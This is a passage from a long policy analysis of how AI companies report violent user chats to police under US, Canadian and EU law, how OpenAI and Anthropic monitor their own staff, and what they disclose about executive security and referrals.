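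No ruling on that request had been reported by 5 December. But Corley's order on secrecy was a setback for OpenAI. According to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), largely unredacted complaints are due in the public court record on 8 December, and the two sides have a week from the order to discuss what to redact in the full chat logs. The judge allowed redactions for instructions on making explosives and other weapons. Once the logs are public, outsiders will be able to judge how alarming the chats were.

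Florida's suit is more about how OpenAI marketed ChatGPT than about calling the police. In June the state's attorney general accused OpenAI and Altman of presenting ChatGPT as safe while hiding its dangers, particularly to children. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The state cited the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which two people died and the accused gunman had allegedly consulted ChatGPT. It is also criminally investigating OpenAI over the attack. An OpenAI spokesperson said ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime", according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*.

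*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reported on 28 September that Florida had asked for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. It is unclear whether the court has ruled. Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in their own state's courts, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026).

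A private suit over the Florida State shooting raises the reporting question more directly. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss it, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument about knowledge would be much weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases in California, because OpenAI staff had read those chats, so the company could lose there even if it wins in Florida.

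### Child sexual abuse material

Federal law does require providers to report one kind of content, apparent child sexual abuse material. A provider that learns of such material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. The largest providers face fines of up to $850,000 for a first deliberate failure to report and up to $1 million for later ones.

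AI developers don't have to search for the material. If Congress ordered companies to scan every account, courts might treat the scans as government searches, and defendants could then ask judges to exclude the evidence.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, said Tumbler Ridge showed the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Like the child abuse law, a law on threats could require companies to report what they find without requiring them to scan for it.

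A threshold for reporting violent chats would be much harder to write than one for child abuse images. An abuse image is itself evidence of a crime, and software can match it to a known file. A violent chat often breaks no law, so the reviewer has to predict what the user will do. If legislators punished missed reports as heavily as they do for child abuse material, with no penalty for needless ones, companies would send the police thousands of weak cases.

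The child abuse law applies to the same two kinds of provider as the Stored Communications Act, and OpenAI acknowledges a legal duty to report child abuse material. If ChatGPT is neither kind of service, that duty would seem to disappear along with the Act's privacy protection, so judges may hesitate to put chatbots outside both categories.

### Canada and the European Union

Canada's main federal privacy law for businesses permits a report but doesn't require one. A company may disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. Unlike the American exception, this would allow the company to warn the ex-girlfriend directly. If the user is alive, the company must then tell him about the disclosure in writing without delay.

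That notice could provoke a dangerous user, but the company may be able to avoid giving it. A separate provision lets a business report information to a government institution without notifying the user if the business has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit.

Canadian courts have moved cautiously on professionals' duties as well. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada let a psychiatrist reveal an accused man's detailed plan to murder sex workers, although the psychiatrist had learned of it in a confidential interview for the defence. The court considered how clear, serious and imminent the danger was, but it did not rule that the psychiatrist had a duty to disclose the plan.

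Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, said in September that she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held accountable for criminal conduct arising from their technology. That would punish a company for its part in a crime, which is different from requiring it to report a user beforehand. It is unclear whether any bill introduced in Canada's Parliament in 2026 would create a reporting duty.

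The European Union has gone further. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information that makes it suspect that a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The service must also hand over all the relevant information it has. Fines under the act can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

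This threshold is lower than OpenAI's, because a suspicion is enough and the attack need not be imminent. If a similar law had covered the Tumbler Ridge account, OpenAI would have found it hard to justify not calling the police after some of its own staff wanted to. The act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users, so Article 18 applies to what a host learns, not to everything it stores.

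Whether the EU rule binds chatbots depends on the definition of hosting, which is storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. A saved ChatGPT history seems to fit, because the user typed the prompts and expects to find them later. OpenAI could argue that it stores prompts mainly to generate replies, and that it writes the replies itself. EU courts don't appear to have settled the question.

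The argument that the law covers saved chats seems stronger than the argument against it, at least for the user's own words. It is weaker for a temporary chat, which the user has asked the company not to keep in the history. Until a court decides, an AI company that finds a credible threat by a user in Paris would be unwise to assume that reporting it is optional.

### Florida's written-threat law

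A user can also commit a crime by typing a threat, even if he never acts on it. Florida statute 836.10 applies to anyone who sends, posts or transmits a written threat to kill or injure a person, or to carry out a mass shooting or act of terrorism. The threat must be sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person", as quoted by Tom's Hardware. Prosecutors have used this law to charge the woman who allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office.

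On the prosecution's reading, the statute covers the woman's messages because it requires only that another person *may* view the threat. She sent her words to Anthropic's servers, the company had told users that staff could read flagged chats, and a reviewer did view the threat. The statute doesn't require that she wanted a reader or sent the message to the sheriff.

The defence can answer that she was writing to a machine. By default, Anthropic employees can't read a consumer's chats, and a person saw hers only because software flagged them. If the possibility of access is enough, someone who writes a violent diary entry in an online notes app could also be guilty of a felony, since the app's engineers might be able to open it. Courts usually read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour.

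The law's history partly supports the defence. In 2016 a Florida appeal court threw out a case against a student over threats on Twitter, because the law then covered only threats sent to the victim or the victim's family. Legislators later widened it to cover posts that other people could see. They were probably thinking of social media, but the wording is broad enough to cover more.

The First Amendment may matter more than the wording. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a threats case must prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. Someone who believed that no person would read a chat can hardly have disregarded that risk, so the woman's statement that she used Claude as a diary could be a defence if a jury believes it.

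The Florida man who threatened his ex-girlfriend in ChatGPT pleaded guilty under the same statute, but his plea doesn't settle what the statute means, because no appeal court had to interpret it. The prosecution has the better argument on the text, though the defence may well have the better one on what the woman knew. The result could depend on whether she had any idea that Anthropic reviews chats.

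Other states' laws are harder to apply to private chats. Texas generally requires intent to cause a reaction, such as fear or an emergency response. Prosecutors may struggle to prove that intent against the San Antonio man if he expected only Claude to read his messages. California's main threats law requires that the speaker meant the words as a threat and that the victim was in sustained fear. That may be one reason the San Francisco man who said he had Amodei in his sights had not been charged.

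## How closely do the companies watch their own staff?

An insider-risk team can search the records employees leave on company laptops, at badge readers and, increasingly, in the company's own AI tools. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they guard against theft by insiders, but outsiders know little about which records the companies search or how often.

### How an insider-risk team works

The company vets employees before their first day. It checks that applicants are who they claim to be and, for sensitive jobs, may look for debts or foreign ties that someone could exploit.

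Companies also limit access to reduce what any one person can take. In 2025 Anthropic planned specific permissions for each role, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*. OpenAI uses "information tenting", which lets only staff who have formally joined a project see or discuss it, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*. Constantin relayed a November 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI's offices also have "tented spaces", turnstiles, and separate areas for private and public meeting rooms. Tenting has frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but it protects secrets without requiring anyone to read colleagues' messages.

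Activity logs record who opened a file, copied code or entered a room. OpenAI advertised for a *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* to write and tune rules for detecting problems such as "access abuse and intellectual property theft". Such a rule might raise an alert when an engineer who has just resigned copies 3,000 files at two in the morning.

An analyst would first look for an innocent explanation, such as a manager's request to hand over a project. If there is none, the team may want to read the engineer's messages, copy his laptop's drive and interview him. Lawyers and human resources are normally involved by this stage, because a clumsy accusation can lead to a lawsuit. The security engineer in OpenAI's job advertisement would supply both departments with evidence, but the advertisement doesn't specify who decides whether to search a colleague's messages or fire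 him.

A careful thief can avoid detection in company logs. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets for China. Prosecutors said he pasted the material into a notes app on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them. They also said a colleague scanned the engineer's badge at a Google office while he was in China.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic had recruited people from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles, in which they monitor its own staff. These recruits know how foreign intelligence services approach a target, but they come from workplaces where staff accept lie-detector tests as a condition of a security clearance. Federal law bars most private employers from using these tests, with an exception for some theft investigations.

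OpenAI also trains employees to recognise spies. In one scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and asks about work, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. The company warns staff about agents who offer sex or romance, and tells employees to wipe whiteboards in case spies have recruited the cleaners.

Randy Watt, whose firm sells threat assessments, told Mint that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". He offered no evidence. Even if he is right, most alerts would be false. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, six of whom are stealing secrets, and a rule flags five of the six and 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 50 honest people, so only one in 11 flagged employees would be a thief. That share is still much higher than it would be for a classifier scanning a billion chatbot users, and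 the analyst has far more evidence to clear the other ten.

### The recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and the company fired him the same day. He faces up to five years in prison on a charge of intercepting oral communications.

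Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* describes how cameras recorded the employee's movements. The conference room had no camera, but others in the building had filmed him near it about half a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use the room. OpenAI then added a camera there, which the FBI says recorded him coming in and checking behind the television.

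Prosecutors have since said they found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of which were of OpenAI meetings. He had apparently sorted the files by date, made AI transcripts of some and uploaded others to Dropbox, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). His phone held a photograph of a confidential document on a partnership with another company.

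The evidence of spying is weaker. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government and repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's meetings with Saudi officials. But he would probably know Saudi officials anyway. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which drew on the Financial Times, reports that he was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and had hosted a round table that the Saudi communications minister attended. His lawyers say he has no covert ties to the Saudi government and portray him as an over-curious tinkerer.

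He has pleaded not guilty. In mid-November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. A week later, a prosecutor told the court that the defendant's computer contained trade-secret material. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with a GPS ankle monitor and a curfew, and said "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". The trial is due to start on 20 January, though the defence plans to ask for a delay, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

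The case supports searching rooms more strongly than it supports watching staff more closely. The recordings date from throughout September, so if prosecutors are right, someone bugged OpenAI's meetings for weeks before anyone noticed. Antena 3 reports that a routine check, not a software alert, turned up the device. The footage and the records of his questions to Codex became useful to investigators only after the device was found.

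Tighter access limits might have helped earlier, since an engineer should not be able to use an internal tool to learn about executive meetings that don't concern him. Employees had warned for years that too many people had access to too much information, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Most of OpenAI's code was in one repository, and anyone who could open it could see details of many unrelated projects. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate, restricted repositories. In August, before the device came to light, it reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure.

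### False names and departing staff

Before its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had been trying to get jobs there and that it expected more attempts, Constantin reported. These attempts had already happened, though companies also have reason to list possible risks in such filings because investors can sue over omissions. People have also used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in similar schemes. OpenAI found people using its models to mass-produce tailored résumés and answer interview questions for remote technology jobs, and Anthropic (2025) described North Korean workers who used Claude to win such jobs and keep them.

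Vetting can expose an applicant's false name, but it can't identify a real employee who will come under pressure after being hired. That risk is the best argument for continuing to monitor staff. Anthropic warned of it too, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its most capable models at the time, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated thieves who already had access to systems handling the model weights. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses the company of quietly dropping a commitment to strong protection against insiders. The narrower standard was more honest than promising protection Anthropic could not deliver, but employees with that access could do the most damage.

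A more ordinary worry is that departing employees will take confidential files to a competitor. Apple alleges that OpenAI stole at least 481 trade secrets through people it hired from Apple, and that OpenAI's hardware chief had moved tens of thousands of confidential files to a personal computer, according to Mekelburg's *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role*. OpenAI denies the allegations and accuses Apple of trapping staff who want to leave. OpenAI has also alleged that a former employee took files on an unreleased AI product to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

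Such suspicions can be hard to prove. In June a judge threw out xAI's suit over staff who had moved to OpenAI, because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used xAI's trade secrets, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

### Whistleblowers, organisers and foreign staff

A whistleblower can look exactly like a thief in an activity log, because both may open files outside their own project, copy them late at night and contact someone outside the company. Questions to an internal AI tool reveal even more than file records, because they show what a person wants to know. If an employee asks which executive overruled a safety test, or how colleagues elsewhere formed a union, the company can infer a good deal about what she may do next.

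Foreign nationals have more to fear from a false alarm than their colleagues do. Someone on an H-1B work visa who loses a job generally has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country. Several Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a security weakness, and much of the industry's best talent comes from China.

Nationality is also a poor guide to who will steal. In 2022 a jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as a Saudi agent after he sold information about the kingdom's critics. He was a citizen of the United States and Lebanon, so a watch list of Saudi nationals would have missed him. Federal law generally bans employers from treating staff worse because of their national origin. Flagging anyone who repeatedly asks about confidential meetings is fairer and more useful than flagging only Saudis who do.

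### Labour law and employee data

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. An employer breaks the law if it spies on that activity or gives staff the impression that it is spying. It can normally set an alert for mass downloads, but it would almost certainly break the law if it added the word "union" to the terms its monitoring searches for.

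Security investigations can be hard to separate from surveillance of workplace organising, as a dispute at Google shows. In November 2019 Google dismissed four employees, some of them active in organising, for what it called systematic searches of other people's documents and calendars. A year later, lawyers for the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labour law, alleged in a complaint that Google had carried out unlawful surveillance and illegally dismissed two organisers, including one of the four. Google said the workers had seriously violated its policies.

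The act has large gaps for AI researchers. It excludes supervisors and managers, and it protects complaints about work more clearly than complaints about danger to the public. It probably covers a joint letter asking for better protection against dismissal, but it may not cover a memo arguing that the next model could help someone build a bioweapon. The usual remedy is reinstatement with back pay, which is a small cost to a company worth a trillion dollars.

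The California Consumer Privacy Act has covered employees in full since January 2023, so they can ask to see and correct their files much as outsiders can. An employer must also tell them what kinds of personal data it collects and why, but they can't necessarily refuse to provide it. Anthropic says in its privacy notice for applicants and staff that it may be unable to employ someone who withholds information it needs.

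From January 2027, further state rules will cover software that replaces human judgement in decisions such as dismissal. A company can largely avoid them by having a person properly review each case, which it should do anyway.

### What SB 53 protects

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026 and gives stronger protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report violations of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act on the report.

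If such an employee sues over retaliation, she only has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have punished her anyway. It will struggle to do so if it began searching her messages the week after she complained.

SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover going to a journalist, and they leave out many people who might find something alarming, such as an engineer in another department. California's general whistleblower law may protect that engineer if he reports what he reasonably believes is illegal, but much that is dangerous in AI is lawful.

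SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But if an employee fills in a reporting form on a work laptop, the activity logs may show when she opened it, and the security team could identify her. An outside firm should run the service, and staff should be able to use it from their own phones. SB 53 also requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from insiders, so it encourages internal reporting as well as monitoring that can expose the employees who report.

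Lawsuits can also expose sources. Cybernews' *OpenAI hounds AI safety advocate over alleged link to Elon Musk* reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group that supported SB 53, said OpenAI had subpoenaed his private messages, including those with former OpenAI employees. The subpoena came in OpenAI's litigation with Musk. Calvin objected and handed over nothing, but the subpoena might reasonably have made former employees more cautious about talking to advocates.

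### Dismissals over leaks

The best-known dispute over a dismissal involves Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in April 2024 over an alleged leak. In 2023 he had written a memo warning that China could infiltrate the company and shared it with some board members after a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages.

Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he received a formal warning for taking the memo to the board. He said the alleged leak was a safety planning document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive material. He also said the company told him that the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI said that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

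Both sides could be partly right. Sending an internal document to outsiders may well have broken a rule, and SB 53 would not have protected it. But if the company fired him instead of warning him because of the memo, it punished him partly for reporting a weakness to the people who oversee it. The public can't settle this without the investigators' records.

Other cases are less well documented. Meta said in February 2025 that it had dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information and expected to dismiss more. The same month, an xAI engineer resigned after posting his own ranking of AI models, which included the unreleased Grok 3. He said xAI had told him to delete the post or lose his job, although Musk had already discussed the model publicly. xAI doesn't appear to have given its own account.

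### Who should approve a search?

An insider-risk team should be free to respond to an alert, but it should need permission from someone outside the security department to read an employee's messages. That person should not answer to anyone the employee has complained about. An outside lawyer who reports to independent directors would be a good choice. The company's own lawyers are a weaker choice because they may have to defend the company against the same employee.

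The investigator should write down the suspicion, the records needed and the dates to search before looking at anything. This makes it harder to pick out a troublesome person and then look for an offence. In an emergency, such as a large transfer of model weights in progress, the team should cut off access at once and seek approval for the search afterwards.

The approver also needs to know whether the employee has recently made a complaint, but the investigators must not learn this from the approver. The firm that runs the anonymous reporting service could check the name privately and ask for a second review if it finds a match. This works only for people who gave the firm their names. For the others, the best protection is a rule that bars investigators from searching for the source of a safety report.

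OpenAI published a policy in 2024 that lets staff raise concerns anonymously and forbids retaliation, but a ban on retaliation does not determine who may order a search of staff. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic or any other AI developer requires approval for such searches from outside the security team. Anthropic could at least log searches of its own staff, as it logs access to some business customers' content, and show the log to a director.

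## What do the companies disclose, and who checks them?

The most detailed public figures on security at AI developers cover the cost of guarding executives, because US rules require listed companies to report it. No US law appears to make a company reveal how many people its security team keeps files on. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how many users it has reported to the police.

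### The price of guarding an executive

In 2025 Anthropic spent $2.75 million on personal security for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and $1.29 million on protection, home security and transport for his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Financial Express (2026) took these figures from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing. Security made up about 15% of Dario Amodei's reported pay of $17.96 million. Anthropic spent another $97,055 on private flights for him.

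These sums are large but not surprising. Keeping one guard on duty at all times takes 8,760 hours a year. At an assumed $100 an hour for a trained bodyguard, that costs $876,000, so $2.75 million would pay for about three guards on duty at a time, perhaps one at the house and two who travel with him.

Anthropic probably spends a good deal more on protecting its leaders than the two reported figures. They don't include the cost of protecting the other founders, top executives and families whom the team reportedly guards, or the cost of the analysts who keep files on persons of interest. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, began receiving security only in 2026.

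The table compares 2025 figures from Financial Express, filings described by The Wall Street Journal, Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), and Alphabet's equivalent document (2026). The last two report on pay before each company's annual shareholders' meeting.

| Company | Person protected | Security cost in 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | $22.5 million | Homes and personal travel ($8.5 million), plus a $14 million allowance for further security for him and his family |
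| Alphabet | Sundar Pichai, chief executive | $8.8 million | Home security, monitoring, a car and driver, and guards on all journeys |
| Oracle | Mostly Larry Ellison, chairman | $5.6 million | Mainly security at home |
| Palantir | Executives | Nearly $3 million | No breakdown |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | $2.75 million | Personal security |
| Anthropic | Daniela Amodei, president | $1.29 million | Protection, home security and transport |

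Alphabet's figure includes guards on business trips, while Meta's covers only homes and personal travel, so the real gap between Zuckerberg and Pichai is probably wider than it appears from the figures.

The share of technology companies in the S&P 500 that disclosed spending on executive protection rose from 26.8% in 2021 to 38.1% in 2025, according to the research firm Equilar. Some of that rise could come from more careful reporting. Spending rose by 150% at Palantir and by 85.5% at Oracle in a year, but Meta's spending on Zuckerberg, by far the largest, fell by about 8%. All of these figures predate the attack on Sam Altman's house.

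The people who run AI labs inside larger companies can be missing from the figures. Alphabet reports pay for five executives, not including Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. If Alphabet pays for guards at his home, shareholders can't see the cost.

### Why a bodyguard counts as pay

Since 2006 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, has treated security at an executive's home or on personal trips as a perquisite, meaning a benefit on top of salary. It reasoned that such protection is not directly related to doing the job (Ho, 2026, *SEC nears proposal to scale back executive compensation disclosures*). A benefit is exempt only if it is "integrally and directly related" to the executive's duties, as a guard in the office lobby would be. National Law Review calls this test narrow.

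Meta and Alphabet disclose what they spend on security for their chief executives but dispute that it is a personal benefit. Alphabet argues that Pichai needs protection because of his job, and Meta argues that people who dislike the company direct their anger at Zuckerberg. They have a point, because the man accused of firebombing Altman's gate went on to OpenAI's headquarters the same morning. But guards at home also keep out burglars, and many people that rich would pay for some protection themselves.

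Anthropic told investors that a security study supported its spending. In such a study, a consultant assesses the threats to an executive and recommends protection, which gives directors grounds for approving the cost. An executive may owe no income tax on some company-paid protection, such as a guarded car, if it responds to a real threat connected with the job, and an independent study is one way to establish that. Otherwise, the tax can be large. Meta spent $1,027,700 on security for Javier Olivan, its chief operating officer, and another $913,076 to cover the tax on it.

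A study doesn't excuse a company from reporting the cost to shareholders. It is also a limited check, because the company chooses and pays the consultant, who may have little reason to recommend fewer guards. It is unclear who wrote Anthropic's study or what threats it found.

On 13 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed raising the reporting threshold for an executive's perquisites from $10,000 to $150,000 a year, and limiting the pay tables in most cases to the chief executive and chief financial officer. Companies would also have more freedom to decide what counts as a perquisite, as long as they did so reasonably and in good faith. According to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive Compensation Disclosure Rules* (2026), a company could stop reporting its chief executive's round-the-clock guards if it concluded that they were integral to the job.

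Companies could then stop disclosing most of the figures in the table. Daniela Amodei and Larry Ellison are neither chief executives nor finance chiefs, so their companies would no longer have to report on them. Alphabet and Meta already say their chief executives' security is not a perquisite, so they would presumably stop reporting it.

If the SEC adopts the change in 2027, companies could first use it in the proxy statements they publish in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). Spending in 2026, the year of the attack on Altman's house, should therefore still be disclosed under the current rules. A separate proposal from May could matter more to Anthropic, because it would give newly listed companies lighter pay disclosure for at least five years. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposal Would Significantly Reduce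 Executive Pay Disclosure* (2026) stresses that this is not yet law either.

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, argues that today's threats make constant protection a necessity rather than a luxury. A month after the attack in San Francisco, two partners at the law firm Baker McKenzie wrote to the SEC, in the firm's *Supplemental Submission on the Executive Compensation Rules*, that they had repeatedly seen boards delay or reduce protection because it inflates the executive pay they have to report. They also warned that attackers could use the disclosures to find out who is poorly protected.

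Investor advocates want the SEC to keep the rules. The agency received 1,031 copies of a form letter asking it to maintain or strengthen pay disclosure, but the passages Ho quotes are about matters such as the gap between executives' and workers' pay rather than bodyguards.

Baker McKenzie's partners advise companies, so they have an interest in lighter rules, but both of their objections have some merit. A board shouldn't hesitate to hire a guard for fear of headlines about pay. An attacker who read Anthropic's prospectus could also work out that the company had reported no security for its finance chief in 2025, although he had some by then. But an annual spending total doesn't reveal the guards' schedules or positions.

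The SEC could meet both objections by having companies publish one total for the security of all senior executives, outside the pay table. Nobody could mistake that total for salary or use it to work out which executive has no guard. It would also cover people such as Hassabis, and shareholders would still notice if the cost tripled.

### What OpenAI can keep private

OpenAI doesn't have to publish any of this because its shares don't trade on a public market. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but Altman has signalled that it won't go ahead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). SEC staff can read the draft prospectus in a confidential filing, but the public sees it only if the company proceeds.

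The nonprofit that controls OpenAI files an annual tax return that lists its leaders' pay, but the form has no separate line for bodyguards. The cost of protecting Altman, who has faced the most serious known attack on an AI executive, is therefore not public.

### Requests from the police and reports to them

Technology companies regularly publish how often governments ask them for users' data. Anthropic's report for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests, but it doesn't count referrals.

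The zero doesn't mean that Anthropic gave the police nothing about dangerous users. If the company keeps the same categories, its reports for 2026 need not include its calls about the Oklahoma customer, the threat to Dario Amodei, the Florida sheriff's office or the man in South Korea. A referral might appear only if the police came back with a warrant for the rest of the chat. It would then be counted as a government request, even though Anthropic had contacted the police first.

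OpenAI also publishes counts of government requests. Google and Meta have done so for more than a decade, and their counts include emergency requests. None of the three appears to publish how many chatbot users it has reported over violence, how many of those reports were false alarms, or how many people its security team has on file. Anthropic's figures on bans don't separate bans for violent threats from other bans.

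Companies can count referrals when they have to. The national center that receives reports of child sexual abuse material publishes yearly totals for each company. OpenAI made about 75,000 of these reports in the first half of 2025. Companies send reports about violence to whichever police force seems right, so no outside body can add them up and only the companies could provide totals.

### Who could look inside

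California's privacy agency can audit a company, demand documents and fine it for each violation. It could check, for example, whether Anthropic responds properly when a Californian asks to see her security file. State rules that took effect in January 2026 also require companies to write a risk assessment if they use software to draw conclusions about employees' behaviour or reliability from systematic observation. Much insider-risk software seems to fit that description. The agency can ask to read the assessment, but companies that were using such software before the rules took effect have until the end of 2027 to write it. The agency is not known to have examined any AI developer's security team.

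European privacy regulators can demand a company's files and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Italy's regulator showed it was willing to act against OpenAI when it blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, but that case was about training data, age checks and what OpenAI told users, not threat monitoring.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and four other companies to explain how they monitor companion-style chatbots for harm to children, and how they use or share personal information from the conversations. Anthropic was not among the seven. The commission asked about harm to users, so the answers may reveal little about users who threaten other people.

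The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring companies to publish error rates. Hosting services, except small ones, must report at least once a year on the accuracy and possible error rate of the software they use to moderate content. Even if saved chats count as hosted content, a single error rate for spam, fraud and violence together would not show how often the software mistakes a novelist's writing for a real threat of violence.

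Courts can get much more, because a judge in a lawsuit can order a company to hand over reviewers' notes and the emails in which managers argued about a referral. The judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases has already refused to keep the attacker's chats secret. But courts act only when someone sues, and a person with an unjustified security file is less likely to sue than the family of someone killed in an attack, because that person usually doesn't know the file exists. Lawsuits will therefore tend to push companies to report more people, whether or not they should.

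Political pressure has also pushed toward more reporting. OpenAI put its looser referral criteria in writing only after Canadian ministers pressed it. No legislature appears to have investigated cases in which an AI developer reported harmless people. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it mainly covers very large-scale harm that AI models cause or make possible, so a user's threat to shoot someone would not normally qualify.

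Auditors check threat monitoring more narrowly. A financial auditor looks mostly at what it costs. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay outside firms to examine how they protect customer data, under a standard called SOC 2. Such an auditor might test whether only authorised staff can open certain records, but wouldn't assess whether a reviewer was right to call the police.

Outside shareholders have little power over Anthropic. Under the structure in its prospectus, Amodei and his six co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The founders could therefore vote down a request for a report on the company's person-of-interest files, which exist partly to protect the founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with the right to elect most of the board, is a more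 promising check because it could choose directors who would ask for one.

Meta's shareholders vote on executive pay, including Zuckerberg's security, only every three years. The vote is advisory, and he controls the company.

An independent reviewer with access to a sample of files could check for both kinds of error without waiting for a lawsuit. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have appointed one for this work. eBay got an outside monitor only after its security staff had terrorised two people and prosecutors had intervened.

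In practice, journalists have been the most effective check. Most of what the public knows about Anthropic's referrals comes from police records that the Journal, the *San Francisco Standard* and others obtained. But a police record exists only if somebody called the police. If an analyst keeps a file on a harmless critic for five years without calling anyone, reporters have no record to request.

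### What they could publish

Critics of referrals, such as Brinsa, have asked mostly for clearer rules. Numbers would be at least as useful, and four counts, published twice a year, would cover most of what is missing:

- How many users' chats staff read because of suspected violence, and how many of those users they cleared.

- How many users the company reported to the police, with threats against the company counted separately, and what the police found where the company knows.

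- How many people later committed serious violence after the company had flagged their accounts. OpenAI's discovery of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account shows that such checks are possible.

- How many person-of-interest files the security team opened, closed and still holds.

The companies' known objections to disclosure, as in the Amodei and Tumbler Ridge cases, are mostly about the contents of chats. Those objections don't apply to a count, which includes no text from the chats.

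Privacy could still be a problem when the numbers are small. If Anthropic reported one referral in Florida in September, anyone who read the news would know who had been referred and might learn something new about the case. The company could avoid this by publishing only national totals, or ranges. US law already lets companies report secret national security demands in bands such as 0 to 499, but a band that wide would reveal almost nothing about referrals, so bands of ten would be better.

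A company might also object that attackers could learn from the figures. That is a good reason to withhold the exact phrases that trigger a review, but not to hide totals, because someone planning an attack gains nothing useful from knowing that the company made 200 referrals rather than 150.

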